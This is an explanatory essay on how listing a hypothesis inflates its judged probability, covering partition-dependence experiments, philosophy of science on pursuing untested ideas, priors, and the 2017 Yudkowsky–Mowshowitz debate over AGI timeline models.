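judged probability = w × equal share + (1 − w) × own estimate

Here w is the weight on equal shares. For example, a passenger might have w = 0.25 and personal estimates of 60% for the signals, 30% for staff and 10% for everything else, including 1% for animals.

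| Cause | Own estimate | Judged, three options | Judged, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal fault | 60% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Staff shortage | 30% | 30.8% | 28.8% |
| Animal on the line | 1% | (in "anything else") | 7.0% |
| Anything else | 10%, or 9% without animals | 15.8% | 13.0% |

The animal gets seven times the probability that the passenger's own knowledge supports, as if there were nearly three bits of extra evidence for it. Almost all of its 7% comes from the equal share, which is a quarter of 25%. A cause with a one-in-a-million chance would therefore get 6.25%, an error of about 16 bits. People probably don't go that far, since many would give an absurd option zero, and the IBM result suggests that the model already overstates the effect at one in 30. But when an option sounds respectable, its presence on the list can affect the probability people give it more than its actual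 likelihood does.

Mentioning an option may do little unless people have to give it a separate probability. Fox and Robert Clemen asked people for the probability that the next top-ranked American business school would be a school other than Wharton. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that the answer didn't rise when the question named Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford as examples, but rose significantly when people had to give each school its own probability. Most people would have thought of these famous schools anyway, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from mentioning something obscure. It suggests that Yudkowsky's detective does more damage by writing Mortimer's name on a list of suspects, with a percentage beside it, than by saying it aloud.

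### Experts and markets

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five studies and found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject. In one, business students who had studied probability judged how likely two stock indices were to close the year in each of four ranges. Some saw "4,000 or below" as one of the four ranges, and others saw it split into three of them. For Jakarta's index, about which most said they knew nothing, the median was 25% for the single range and 75% for the three together, which matches an equal split among the four ranges. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%. The students had assigned themselves to a version by the last digit of their telephone numbers, so again they had little reason to treat the ranges as a hint.

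The experts in the fifth study were members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom elicit probabilities from other people for a living. They estimated the chance that the society would have more than 1,000 members in five years. The median estimate was 12% when "more than 1,000" was one of five categories, and 27% when it was split into four of the five. Dividing the probability equally among the categories would have given 20% and 80%. Under the mixing formula, these medians imply a weight of about 0.25 on equal shares and an underlying estimate of about 9%. The same calculation gives the students a weight of 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for Jakarta. These figures are rough and come from the medians of different groups, but they suggest that knowledge greatly reduces the bias without removing it.

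The effect also persists when people compete for money. Colin Camerer, Fox and two colleagues at the University of Münster had 192 people trade contracts on future events, as summarised in The Journalist's Resource's *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*. A contract's price serves as the market's probability for the event. Traders priced a temperature in Münster of 20 to 23.9°C at 0.354 and anything above that at 0.496, a total of 0.85. A single contract covering both ranges traded at only 0.707. The gap was wider for sports and widest for finance, which is evidence that financial questions aren't immune, even though the IBM questions failed to replicate. The researchers also found a bias towards equal probabilities in 153 real markets on economic statistics, although those markets gave adequate predictions overall.

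Evidence from consumer choice is less consistent. Fox and colleagues found that people pick a sweet more often when it has its own bowl than when it shares one. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2017), in *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, tested this in three experiments with 300 participants and found no effect in adults, though Li and Feldman later replicated other experiments from Fox and colleagues' paper. People spread their choices partly because they like variety, so these results are weak evidence about belief.

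### Remedies

The best-known remedy for an overrated hypothesis is to think of others. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) had people explain one possible outcome and then a different one. Explaining the second outcome reduced the bias towards the first, even when the second wasn't the direct opposite, as long as people found it plausible. Thinking of alternatives would probably help the police in Largeville, who had stopped thinking about anyone but Mortimer. But somebody who then assigns probabilities may give each new alternative more than it deserves.

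Warnings seem to do little. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, found that people overestimated some causes of death partly because those causes were memorable or easy to imagine. Participants couldn't avoid these biases even when told to. An experiment described by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb tested a decision about money rather than a judgment of probability. People divided financial aid for students between six income brackets. The instructions explicitly said that the brackets were arbitrary and that any of them could receive 0% or 100%, yet families earning up to $75,000 received 96% of the aid when five of the brackets covered them and only 48% when one did.

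Letting people express their uncertainty as a range doesn't solve the problem either. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, participants gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. Both could in principle have avoided the bias, but the answers still depended on the partition.

Giving people more experience is a better way to reduce this bias. Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich showed participants shapes flashing on a screen, then asked how often each had appeared. When the shapes appeared more slowly and more often, the estimates depended much less on the partition, though some bias remained.

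Another approach is to correct the bias after people give their estimates. An analyst can ask about the same event under two partitions, estimate how far the answers lean towards equal shares, and subtract that part, as in the calculation for the Decision Analysis Society. Clemen and Ulu developed a correction based on their model and reported preliminary evidence that it reduces the bias. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, also favoured correcting with a model because they found that people stayed anchored even when the questionnaire was carefully designed. A correction requires either several answers from each person or a good guess at w, which varies with knowledge.

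### Forecasters who weigh several models

Forecasters often take a weighted average of several models' results. Suppose three models of AI progress put the chance of AGI by some date at 60%, 50% and 40%. With equal weights, the forecast is 50%. Someone then proposes a fourth model, which gives 2%. If all four get equal weights, the forecast falls to 38%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If the evidence justified only a 1% weight for the new model, the forecast should have fallen by about half a percentage point.

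The experiments make this a reasonable worry, especially when a forecaster knows little about how the models have performed, but they don't establish how large the error is. Participants judged events such as hot Sundays and late-starting cars, and a probability for an event is easier to check than a weight for a model. A forecaster may also have good reasons for equal weights, such as similar records for all the models. Even if people generally overrate listed options, whether a particular model is overrated depends on the evidence for that model.

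Keeping the list of models short doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster who leaves out a good model will probably overrate the rest. In the fault-tree experiment, people who saw fewer causes became too confident in the ones they saw. It is safer to write down the reasons for each model's weight before averaging, and then to check whether merging two similar models or splitting one changes the forecast.

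## Objections about when a hypothesis may be considered without evidence

Someone has to propose the first candidate hypotheses, and scientists often do so with very little evidence. Forbidding this would rule out a good deal of successful research.

### Considering and believing

The philosopher Karl Popper thought science depends on untested ideas. In *The Problem of Induction* (1959), he described a scientist who starts from an idea "not yet justified in any way", deduces predictions from it and compares them with experiments. He thought there was no logical method of having new ideas, and left the question of where they come from to psychologists. On this view, a detective may think of Mortimer for any reason or none, and can be criticized only for what they do next.

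People can also take a theory seriously without believing it. Popper recalled that few in his circle would have said they believed Einstein's theory of gravitation, though he already saw it as a very different kind of theory from Marxism or psychoanalysis. However, Einstein's theory is a poor example of an idea without evidence, because from the start it accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain.

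Popper also denied that passing tests makes a theory even probable, so a conjecture in his scheme never has a probability that someone would need to justify. His argument therefore doesn't cover a detective's claim that there is a 10% chance that Mortimer did it.

The philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting and pursuing a theory fits better with probabilities. As Duerr and Fischer explain in *Rationally warranted promise* (2025), accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means thinking it worth developing and testing. Someone can pursue a theory while thinking it is probably false. For example, an analogy with another field may be a good enough reason to pursue an idea but a bad reason to accept it.

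Laudan still wanted a reason for pursuit. He held that it is rational to pursue a research tradition that is making faster progress in solving problems than any of its rivals, a rule von Eckardt (1990) criticised in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Duerr and Fischer object that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when few physicists worked on it, and then flourished. They prefer to compare what a project is likely to teach us with the resources it will require.

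The distinction between pursuing a hypothesis and accepting it also applies to forecasting. A forecaster can build a model without evidence for it, to find out what it implies. But giving the model a quarter of the weight in a forecast means partly accepting it, and the forecaster needs evidence to justify that much weight.

### When a cheap test is worth running

The American philosopher Charles Peirce thought that scientists should choose which ideas to test largely by the resources each test requires. Peirce (1901), in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, noted that disproving a single hypothesis can take the whole working lives of several able people, while physics sometimes has an infinite number of hypotheses to consider. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he advised scientists to try a hypothesis they can test in two or three days before one that would take a month, even if the quick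 one seems much less likely. He said that taking up a hypothesis this way "commits us to nothing" and only adds it to the list of those to be tested.

Suppose a builder is about to lay foundations on a street where one plot in a hundred has an old drain under it. If there is a drain, moving the foundations now would cost £5,000, and repairing the damage later would cost £40,000. A survey costs £100 and always finds a drain if there is one. Without the survey, the builder's expected cost is 1% of £40,000, or £400. With it, the expected cost is £100 plus 1% of £5,000, or £150. The survey saves £250 on average, even though it finds nothing 99 times out of 100.

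The builder can order the survey while still believing that the plot is almost certainly clear. But the builder's 1% estimate of the chance of a drain came from knowing the street. The survey pays for itself only if that chance is above about 1 in 350. If it were one in a million, the builder would be spending £100 to avoid an average loss of 3.5p.

Suppose that catching the killer is worth £10 million to Largeville. Mortimer, like anyone else in town, has a one in a million chance of being the killer, so a check that settles whether he did it is worth £10. If the check costs less than £10 a person, the police should be willing to check everyone, and if it costs more, they shouldn't check Mortimer. They might still start with him if he were cheaper to check than other people, perhaps because he was already in the police station to report a stolen bicycle. That is an exception to Yudkowsky's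 rule, because the police would have a good reason to question Mortimer and no evidence against him. They would still have no reason to raise his probability of guilt above one in a million.

Some tests are valuable however they turn out. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012. For decades beforehand, physicists had expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it revealed the particle or ruled it out.

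Peirce thought it a grave mistake to attach much importance to how likely a hypothesis seems beforehand, because such judgments are mostly subjective. But he made an exception for extreme cases, and would not have spent time on someone's claim to be able to turn lead into gold.

Peirce also saw that easy tests wouldn't be enough if the possibilities were endless. He argued that people might as well give up unless they can guess the right answer within a fairly small number of tries. Suppose a physicist facing a million possible theories usually hits on the right one within ten guesses. Narrowing a million theories to ten takes nearly 17 bits of information, so the physicist must have evidence of some kind, even if it is hard to put into words. Peirce thought experience had shown that people have this ability in two subjects, mechanical forces and how people and some animals think and feel.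 In other subjects, an expert's hunch deserves about as much trust as that expert's earlier hunches have earned.

### What other people believe

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that if a tradition thousands of years old places Troy at a certain spot, it is reasonable to favour that spot. Suppose there are 1,000 possible hills, and traditions of this kind name the right one half the time. The tradition then raises the probability of the hill it names from 0.1% to 50%, a gain of about ten bits. An unreliable source can be this informative because a mistaken tradition could have named any of the other 999 hills. But if people always attach such legends to the biggest hill in the district, the tradition is no evidence of where Troy was.

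The strength of a widespread belief as evidence depends on whether people would hold it even if it were false, and on how many of them formed it independently. Suppose each of five experts is four times as likely to endorse a theory if it is true as if it is false. If they judged it separately, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1,024 to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, the ratio is only 4 to 1.

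Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened, because experts don't always say what they think in public. In 1935 the astronomer Arthur Eddington attacked the work of Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose theory implied that black holes could exist. According to Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), the physicists Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli kept supporting Chandrasekhar, but quietly, to avoid offending Eddington. Anyone who counted public statements would have underestimated Chandrasekhar's support. A consensus with a few open dissenters can be more convincing than unanimity, because it suggests that the experts feel free to disagree.

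A whole profession can also share a prejudice. In *Do Scientists Accept Weak Evidence for Socially "Obvious" Theories?* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that scientists often accept poor evidence for stereotypes because the conclusion already seems obvious to them. Her examples include Paul Broca, a 19th-century anatomist who believed that men were innately more intelligent than women and that the gap was growing. His evidence for a growing gap came mainly from thirteen prehistoric skulls, which differed less in size between the sexes than modern skulls do. He and his supporters concluded that women didn't belong in higher education.

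Broca adjusted for body size when he compared the skulls of men of different races. But when he compared women with men, he attributed part of the difference in brain size to lower intelligence in women. He justified this by claiming that women are, on average, a little less intelligent, which assumed the conclusion he was arguing for.

O'Connor thinks the main fault in such cases lies in the priors rather than in how scientists weigh evidence. Suppose a scientist publishes a claim once they are 95% sure of it, which is odds of 19 to 1. Someone who starts at 90% needs a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to 1, or one bit. Someone who starts at 10% needs 171 to 1, or more than seven bits. Both follow Bayes' rule, and many scientists think they should take prior plausibility into account in this way. But if Broca's colleagues would have thought women less intelligent whether or not it was true,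 their agreement gave him no reason to start at 90%.

O'Connor admits that one can find historical examples of any failing, so she also uses simple models of belief to show why this one should be common. She recommends uniformly high standards of evidence for research on social stereotypes. That would sometimes mean ignoring a well-founded prior, but it seems worthwhile in a field where people have good reason to distrust their priors. Scientists could also publish their data with an assessment of how well it fits each theory, so that readers could apply their own priors.

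### How to divide up the possibilities

Suppose someone finds a bicycle lock with a three-digit code and wonders whether the code is 000, the factory setting. The owner either kept that setting or changed it, and treating those two possibilities as equally likely gives 000 a probability of 1/2. Treating all 1,000 possible codes as equally likely gives it a probability of 1/1000. It would take about ten bits of evidence to move from 1/1000 to 1/2, but here the difference comes entirely from how one divides the possibilities. Psychologists have shown that the way possibilities are listed influences people's judgments, but even a perfectly careful reasoner who divided probability equally would face this problem.

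Justifying either number requires knowing something about how people set their locks. If half of all owners leave the code at 000, 1/2 is about right. If a machine gives every lock a random code, 1/1000 is right. If 30% of owners leave the code at 000 and the rest choose at random, the probability is just over 30%. So if someone's only reason for accusing a person of privileging 000 is that there are a thousand codes, the accusation is unsupported too, because a low prior needs justification as much as a high one does.

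Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, don't expect anyone to find a uniquely correct prior for each situation. They think this project, which Jaynes championed, has an "uninspiring track record". They treat a prior as a testable assumption, especially when more data of the same kind are available. If every code were equally likely, the chance of finding even one lock set to 000 among 50 others would be only about 5%, so anyone who found 14 would know that 1/1000 was the wrong prior.

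Many questions don't have 50 similar cases to examine. For these, the best one can do is try several reasonable ways of dividing the possibilities into hypotheses and see whether the conclusion stays the same. If it doesn't, neither side can settle the matter by counting hypotheses.

### Theories nobody has thought of

The right answer may also be missing from the list. The police in Largeville could describe what their list of three left out, since the other 999,997 residents were in the town's records and a quarter of them had brown hair. Scientists rarely know this much about the hypotheses they have left out. One remedy is to give some of the probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above".

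Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a patient has disease A, a 30% chance of disease B and a 10% chance of something else. A blood test then gives an unusual result, which occurs in 1% of people with A and 0.1% of people with B. To update these probabilities, the doctor also needs to know how often the result occurs in people with "something else". Nobody knows this rate, because that category includes diseases that medicine hasn't yet identified.

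| Chance of the result under "something else" | Disease A | Disease B | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor leaves this option out | 95% | 5% | – |
| 1% | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.5% | 89% |

Gelman and Shalizi warn that a catch-all can change the results substantially. Here the doctor could be fairly confident of disease A or nearly dismiss it, depending on a number nobody knows.

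The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have regularly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he gives the example of mechanics, which moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then Newton's and then today's. At each stage, he argues, the evidence people already had also strongly supported the later theories, but nobody had conceived of them. He concludes that today's best theories probably also have well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of. He accepts that current theories are better confirmed than any rival yet developed, and that the historical evidence for his view is fallible.

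Most philosophers of science are unwilling to give up a theory because of rivals that nobody can describe. Philip Kitcher wrote, "Give us a rival explanation", and said that scientists can then judge whether it is a serious threat. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) examines two replies to the criticism that individual scientists may overlook an alternative that science as a whole does not, and finds both replies inadequate.

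Kitcher's demand makes sense for deciding which theory to use, since nobody can work with a theory that doesn't exist yet. It is a less convincing reason to be confident that the theory is true. If Stanford is right, everyone should give the theories on the list somewhat less total probability. But this doesn't support any particular theory from outside the list, because the doubt concerns all the missing theories as a group.

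### Checking a model without a rival

Bayesian updating can't reveal that the true hypothesis is missing from the list of those considered. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but a gambler considers only two models, one in which the coin is fair and one in which it lands heads 90% of the time. The gambler starts with equal confidence in each. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 1,260 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, so the gambler is 99.9% sure that the coin is fair, even though it isn't.

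Gelman and Shalizi describe the general pattern. As data accumulate, the probability concentrates on whichever listed model comes closest to the truth, even if it isn't very close. After n observations, the probability of a model is roughly proportional to

prior × e^(−n(d − d\*))

Here d measures how far a model's predictions are from the truth, and d\* is the smallest d on the list. The fair coin is the closer of the gambler's two models, and for the other, d − d\* is 0.0714. Over 100 tosses that gives a factor of e^7.14, or about 1,260.

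The gambler could discover the mistake by repeatedly simulating 100 tosses of a fair coin. Only about one simulation in 25,000 would produce 70 or more heads. Gelman and Shalizi recommend checks like this, which generate artificial data from a fitted model to see whether the real data look similar. These checks don't require a rival model. By about 1900, they point out, physicists could see that Newtonian physics was in serious trouble, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

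Gelman and his colleagues used this approach to study how income affects voting in the United States. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. The model didn't fit the survey data when they plotted the two together. They then let the effect of income vary between states and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

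The plot gave them a reason to doubt the first model, and the way that model failed also suggested a better one. A failed check can therefore supply some of the evidence that Yudkowsky wants before anyone proposes a new hypothesis. Passing a check adds little support for a model unless the check would probably have caught a serious error.

Gelman and Shalizi would also rather combine two models than give one 40% of the probability and the other 60%. In one model of elections, people vote for the party whose views are closest to their own. In another, they vote for a party on their side of the debate and favour those with stronger positions. Gelman and Shalizi would build a larger model in which voters care both about how close a party's views are to their own and about how strongly it takes their side. Forecasters with several models could try the same, though this is hard when the models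 have little in common. Someone who has to make a decision may still need a weighted average, and Gelman and Shalizi accept that such weights can help with prediction if nobody takes them too seriously.

### A suspect found by searching a database

If privileging the hypothesis were only a human weakness, a careful enough person could safely ignore Yudkowsky's rule. A DNA search is a useful test case because it can lead police to a man nobody had reason to suspect.

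Suppose the killer in Largeville left some DNA in the alley, and the profile would match one innocent person in a million. The police compare it with a database of 50,000 residents and find exactly one match. The search clears the other 49,999, so the killer is either the man who matched or one of the 950,000 untested residents. If every resident was equally likely to be the killer beforehand, the odds between those two possibilities were 1 to 950,000. The match multiplies the man's odds by a million, to 1 to 0.95, which gives him a probability of about 51%.

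This doesn't violate Yudkowsky's rule. The police had no evidence against the man before the search, but they had about 20 bits by the time they learned his name. That is enough to investigate him but far too little to convict him.

His lawyer might object that the police made 50,000 comparisons, which gave them a 5% chance of a match even if the killer wasn't in the database, so the match has a likelihood ratio of only 20 to 1. That ratio is correct, but it applies to whether the killer is somewhere in the database. The prior odds that he is are 50,000 to 950,000, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 19, which is again about 51%. It would be a mistake to multiply the man's own prior odds of one in a million by 20.

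Suppose a detective had picked the man's name at random and then compared his DNA. The match would have raised his probability to 50%, almost the same figure. The detective would have been extraordinarily lucky, but the evidence would have been about as strong. So Yudkowsky's rule about attention is a precaution for people who can't keep track of the probabilities, but giving a suspect a 10% probability without evidence is a mistake for anyone.

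Economists face a similar question when they form a theory after seeing the results it explains, a practice many social scientists distrust. Chen (2025) uses a Bayesian model to argue that this is usually the best approach in modern economics, which has mature theories and enormous datasets. The argument is more plausible when the data are detailed enough to rule out most wrong theories, as a full DNA profile rules out most innocent people. If the profile from the alley matched one person in a thousand, the search would turn up about 50 people, and the police would need another reason to single one out.

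## The 2017 dispute over AI timeline models

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near before working on its safety. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it lets everybody leave the building without looking foolish. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, students alone in a room filling with smoke reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% reacted when two actors beside them pretended not to care. Yudkowsky expected the signs of AGI to be like the smoke, always open to argument, and he expected no alarm that would make it socially safe to act.

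Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could know that AGI was far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky granted that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but he thought they usually say it because they can't see how to do the thing, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

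### The question to the panel

Yudkowsky then described a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident AI could not manage in the next two years.

After a silence, two panellists replied, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. Their examples were a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "the jug wouldn't fit in the cupboard because it was too big", "it" means the jug, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the cupboard. AI had recently scored 50 to 60%, and the panellist who gave this example was confident that no technique would raise that to 80 or 90% within two years. A system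 that scored up to 70% appeared within months. When Yudkowsky wrote, with a year left, the prediction had not been proved wrong. Language models have since passed 90%.

Yudkowsky cared less about the panellists' answers than about the silence after his question. AI can't do something within two years if it can't do it within ten, so researchers who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easier to rule out something for two years. He thought they should have examples ready. He inferred that the panellists had started to build a mental model of future progress only when he asked. Until then, he thought, they had been saying what would calm the hype and please the audience. He credited them with realising, once they thought about it, how hard such predictions are.

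He concluded that most talk of AGI being far away comes from "no models" rather than wrong ones. He said the same of talk that it is near.

As further evidence, he cited a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two machine-learning conferences. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation within 121 years. But a random subset who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave an answer of 44 years. The two milestones are almost the same, so Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the respondents were producing numbers they had no way to estimate.

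Readers of the essay suggested a less damning explanation. The researchers who gave the later date had first estimated when machines would take over four particular occupations, then one they expected to be automated especially late, and then all occupations. They may have felt obliged to make each date later than the last. The reader who proposed this still thought the answers showed that respondents hadn't considered the question for even five minutes.

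### Whether the silence was evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who also writes on rationality and AI, replied within days in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, dated 17 October (GreaterWrong, 2017). He agreed that there would be no fire alarm and that work on safety was urgent. But he thought Yudkowsky had judged the panel unfairly, because even someone with an excellent model would have struggled with that question.

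Mowshowitz imagined having a perfectly detailed model of future AI. If someone asked him how likely machine learning was to put away the dishes within two years, he could calculate an answer, such as 3.74%. Naming the least impressive feat that he was very confident AI could not achieve in that time would take much longer. He would have to decide what "very confident" means, since people use it for anything from under 90% to over 99%, and guess how Yudkowsky and the audience would understand it. He would also have to decide whether "impressive" means difficult, exciting to other researchers, or something else. Then he would have to think of many unimpressive feats, estimate the chance of each, and find the least impressive one that was still unlikely enough.

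The presence of Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, made this harder. Yudkowsky himself had remarked that DeepMind might do whatever the panel named, so a careful panellist would have to raise their probability estimate for any feat before mentioning it.

Even a panellist who had found an answer would have had little reason to give it. Some less impressive feats would probably also remain undone for two years, which would make the answer look poor in hindsight. If the feat did happen, people might laugh, panic or stop trusting the panellist, even though predictions made with 98% confidence should fail one time in fifty. Mowshowitz added that people are bad at judging their own confidence, so an answer given on the spot with 98% confidence would probably be wrong more often than one time in fifty.

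The silence is therefore evidence that the panellists lacked models only if people without models would fall silent more often than people with them. If 90% of researchers without a model would hesitate, and 75% of those with one would, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 to 1, or about a quarter of a bit of evidence. Mowshowitz thought that stopping to think and then answering tentatively was exactly what one should hope to see.

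One reader with a doctorate in physics supported him from experience. This reader couldn't hold the whole question in mind at once, and could answer it only by listing feats that seemed out of reach and picking the least impressive. The reader might have panicked if asked on a stage.

Another reader defended Yudkowsky, arguing that the panellists had used an important meeting, where their words could influence policy, to say confidently that AGI was far away. Even if they couldn't fairly be expected to have a good model, the reader thought it was unfair of them to make that claim without one, and that an embarrassing question might at least have made them think about it.

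Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky was mostly right about what was going on, and explained it by incentives. A researcher who says that AGI is near looks foolish if it doesn't arrive, and if it does, nobody will care what the researcher said. The safe answer is therefore "decades", whatever the researcher's model implies. But Mowshowitz objected that the silence didn't prove Yudkowsky right.

### Ways for AGI to be decades away

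Mowshowitz also doubted that a long-range forecast has to be based on short-range ones. He had watched two well-informed people work through their disagreement about timelines, looking for the points that would change their minds. They discussed many questions and assigned probabilities, and he learned a lot, but concrete short-term predictions never came up.

He then listed reasons someone might conclude that AGI is decades away. Several concern the pace of research. Machine learning might not be making much progress, it might be close to its limits, or progress might slow dramatically because each problem is exponentially harder than the one before.

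Alternatively, the problems may get exponentially harder while spending also grows exponentially. If each step towards AGI costs twice as much as the last and spending doubles every two years, researchers would complete about one step every two years, and fifteen more steps would take about thirty years. A surprising success would change this forecast mainly by attracting money. If spending doubled every year instead, the same fifteen steps would take about fifteen years.

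Other possibilities concern what people choose to work on. Companies want AI that earns money or scores well on tests, and pursuing those goals might never lead to AGI, even if another path within machine learning would. Mowshowitz noted that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had described the company as "following the gradient". A pessimist might add that our civilisation can't sustain any effort that goes against such incentives. It might also have lost the ability to carry out whatever ambitious project AGI requires, or might collapse or give up the research first.

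The remaining distance to AGI might also be very large. If AGI is 100 steps away and nobody thinks researchers can complete more than three a year, it is at least 33 years off. Completing three steps in a year when everyone expected one would be surprising, but it wouldn't change that minimum.

Lastly, machine learning might never lead to AGI, however much it improves. It could keep mastering practical tasks while AGI depended on an entirely different type of thought, or on something we wouldn't call thought at all.

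Mowshowitz wrote that most of these models set an upper limit on what AI will do in the next two years, but that the limit is so high it hardly matters. A panellist who held one of them could sincerely believe that AGI was decades away and still be unable to rule out any modest feat in that time. He also thought that reliably knowing AGI was forty years away would itself be quite a fire alarm.

### What a win at Go shows

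Computer programs had recently beaten leading professionals at Go and at heads-up no-limit hold 'em, a two-player form of poker, sooner than many people expected. Mowshowitz argued that, under the models he had listed, we learn more from such a success about how hard the task was than about how fast AI is progressing.

He took the two games to show that one kind of problem was easier for AI than people had thought. Such problems have exact rules, an opponent, and a current position that one can write down briefly, though it could continue in an enormous number of ways. He allowed that estimates of overall progress should move too, but "perhaps we shouldn't update much". He concluded that a person can reasonably hold an insensitive model, in which impressive short-term advances barely change the expected date of AGI.

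Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning about chess. He argued that people don't know in advance how much thinking a task requires, so AI's first impressive feats will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He wrote that the main lesson of IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 was that a computer could play superb chess with techniques that don't easily generalise to anything else.

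Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz agreed that a success can reveal that a task was easy, but they disagreed about how far this explained AlphaGo's success at Go. Yudkowsky judged the result by how the program worked. DeepMind's program seemed to him to apply fairly general methods to one game, which suggested that existing techniques would go further towards generality than people had expected. He admitted that anyone could still argue that Go had merely proved easy, and that he didn't know whether a win at Go meant AGI was ten years away.

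He expected people to remain about equally uncertain until very near the end, because after each breakthrough they still wouldn't know how many more were needed for AGI. One commenter compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is 20 at the start and still 20 after any number of failures, so a sensible person expects to need 20 more rolls even just before the 1 appears. The commenter thought this was a normal part of being uncertain and not a problem.

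### The charge of privileging the hypothesis

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post quoted the passage about insensitive models and asked, "why should we privilege those models?" The commenter also asked why anyone should assign them significant priors, and "What evidence has brought those hypotheses to our attention?" Yudkowsky had wanted the detectives in Largeville to answer the same question before they discussed Mortimer.

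Mowshowitz had explained what each model would imply if true, but had given almost no evidence for any of them. The commenter objected that being able to hold a model is no reason to trust it, and asked how probable the underlying reasons were. The commenter discussed only one of those reasons, the idea of a different kind of thought, and attributed it to a forum user called Sarah. The commenter thought she had missed the point, but didn't explain how.

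Someone named Sarah, who thought AI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did, had also replied to his essay. He had argued that outsiders can't tell how far the leading project has got. She agreed that a laboratory might secretly have a powerful AI, but said that seeing no sign of one is still weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The commenter next argued that insensitive models rule out too little. A prediction that a coin will land either heads or tails is always right but gives no information. Similarly, if a forecaster keeps saying that AGI is distant whether AI achieves astonishing things or falls short of what people predicted, no result in the near future can count against the forecast. The commenter called such a model unfalsifiable and therefore unscientific.

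A forecaster might try to avoid this charge by responding to failures but not to successes. The commenter replied that this would break conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a probability of 30% and thinks there is a 40% chance of an astonishing result next year. The forecaster will lower the 30% to 25% if there is no such result, and leave it at 30% if there is one. The average of the later probabilities is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 25%, or 27%, when it should be 30%. To keep the 30% today and the 25% after a failure, the forecaster would have to raise the estimate to 37.5% after a success.

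Mowshowitz hadn't proposed treating failures and successes differently, and his post doesn't discuss how a failure should affect a timeline. The two charges together form a dilemma. A forecaster who ignores successes must either ignore failures too, which makes the forecast untestable in the short term, or respond only to failures, which breaks the rule.

The commenter also distrusted the lesson Mowshowitz drew from Go and poker. In the commenter's view, the more amazing an achievement is, the more it should bring forward the expected date of AGI. The commenter called the alternative conclusion, that the task was easier than people thought, "a fully general counterargument", one that works equally well against any evidence. A sceptic could draw that conclusion from every AI achievement and never change the forecast.

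One reply to the comment consisted of the words "Emphatic agreement". Another reader was glad to see the models written down. This reader said that people really do believe many of them and discuss them in person, but had rarely set them out online. The reader thought writing them down was worthwhile even if they were wrong.

Mowshowitz was arguing partly that a panellist could have a model of AGI without having predictions for the next two years. This report that thoughtful people hold such models is enough to support that point, whether or not the models are likely to be true. It does less to support his other claim, that holding such a model is reasonable, and that was the claim for which the commenter demanded evidence.

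### Predicting the climate without the weather

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had missed that people can predict long-term changes in the climate without being able to predict the weather. A forecaster in London can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next March, because that depends on details of the atmosphere that nobody can track so far ahead. The forecaster can still be confident that July will be warmer than January, because the tilt of the earth causes the seasons.

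If AI progress is like weather and climate, the order in which machines master Go, poker and loading a dishwasher might be as unpredictable as rain, while the date of AGI depends on slower, steadier trends such as growth in spending. A researcher could then have a sound forecast for the coming decades without being able to predict the next two years. This comparison is the most intuitive form of Mowshowitz's position. It also offers an answer to the charge that insensitive models are unscientific, since people don't reject climate science for failing to predict whether it will rain on a given day.

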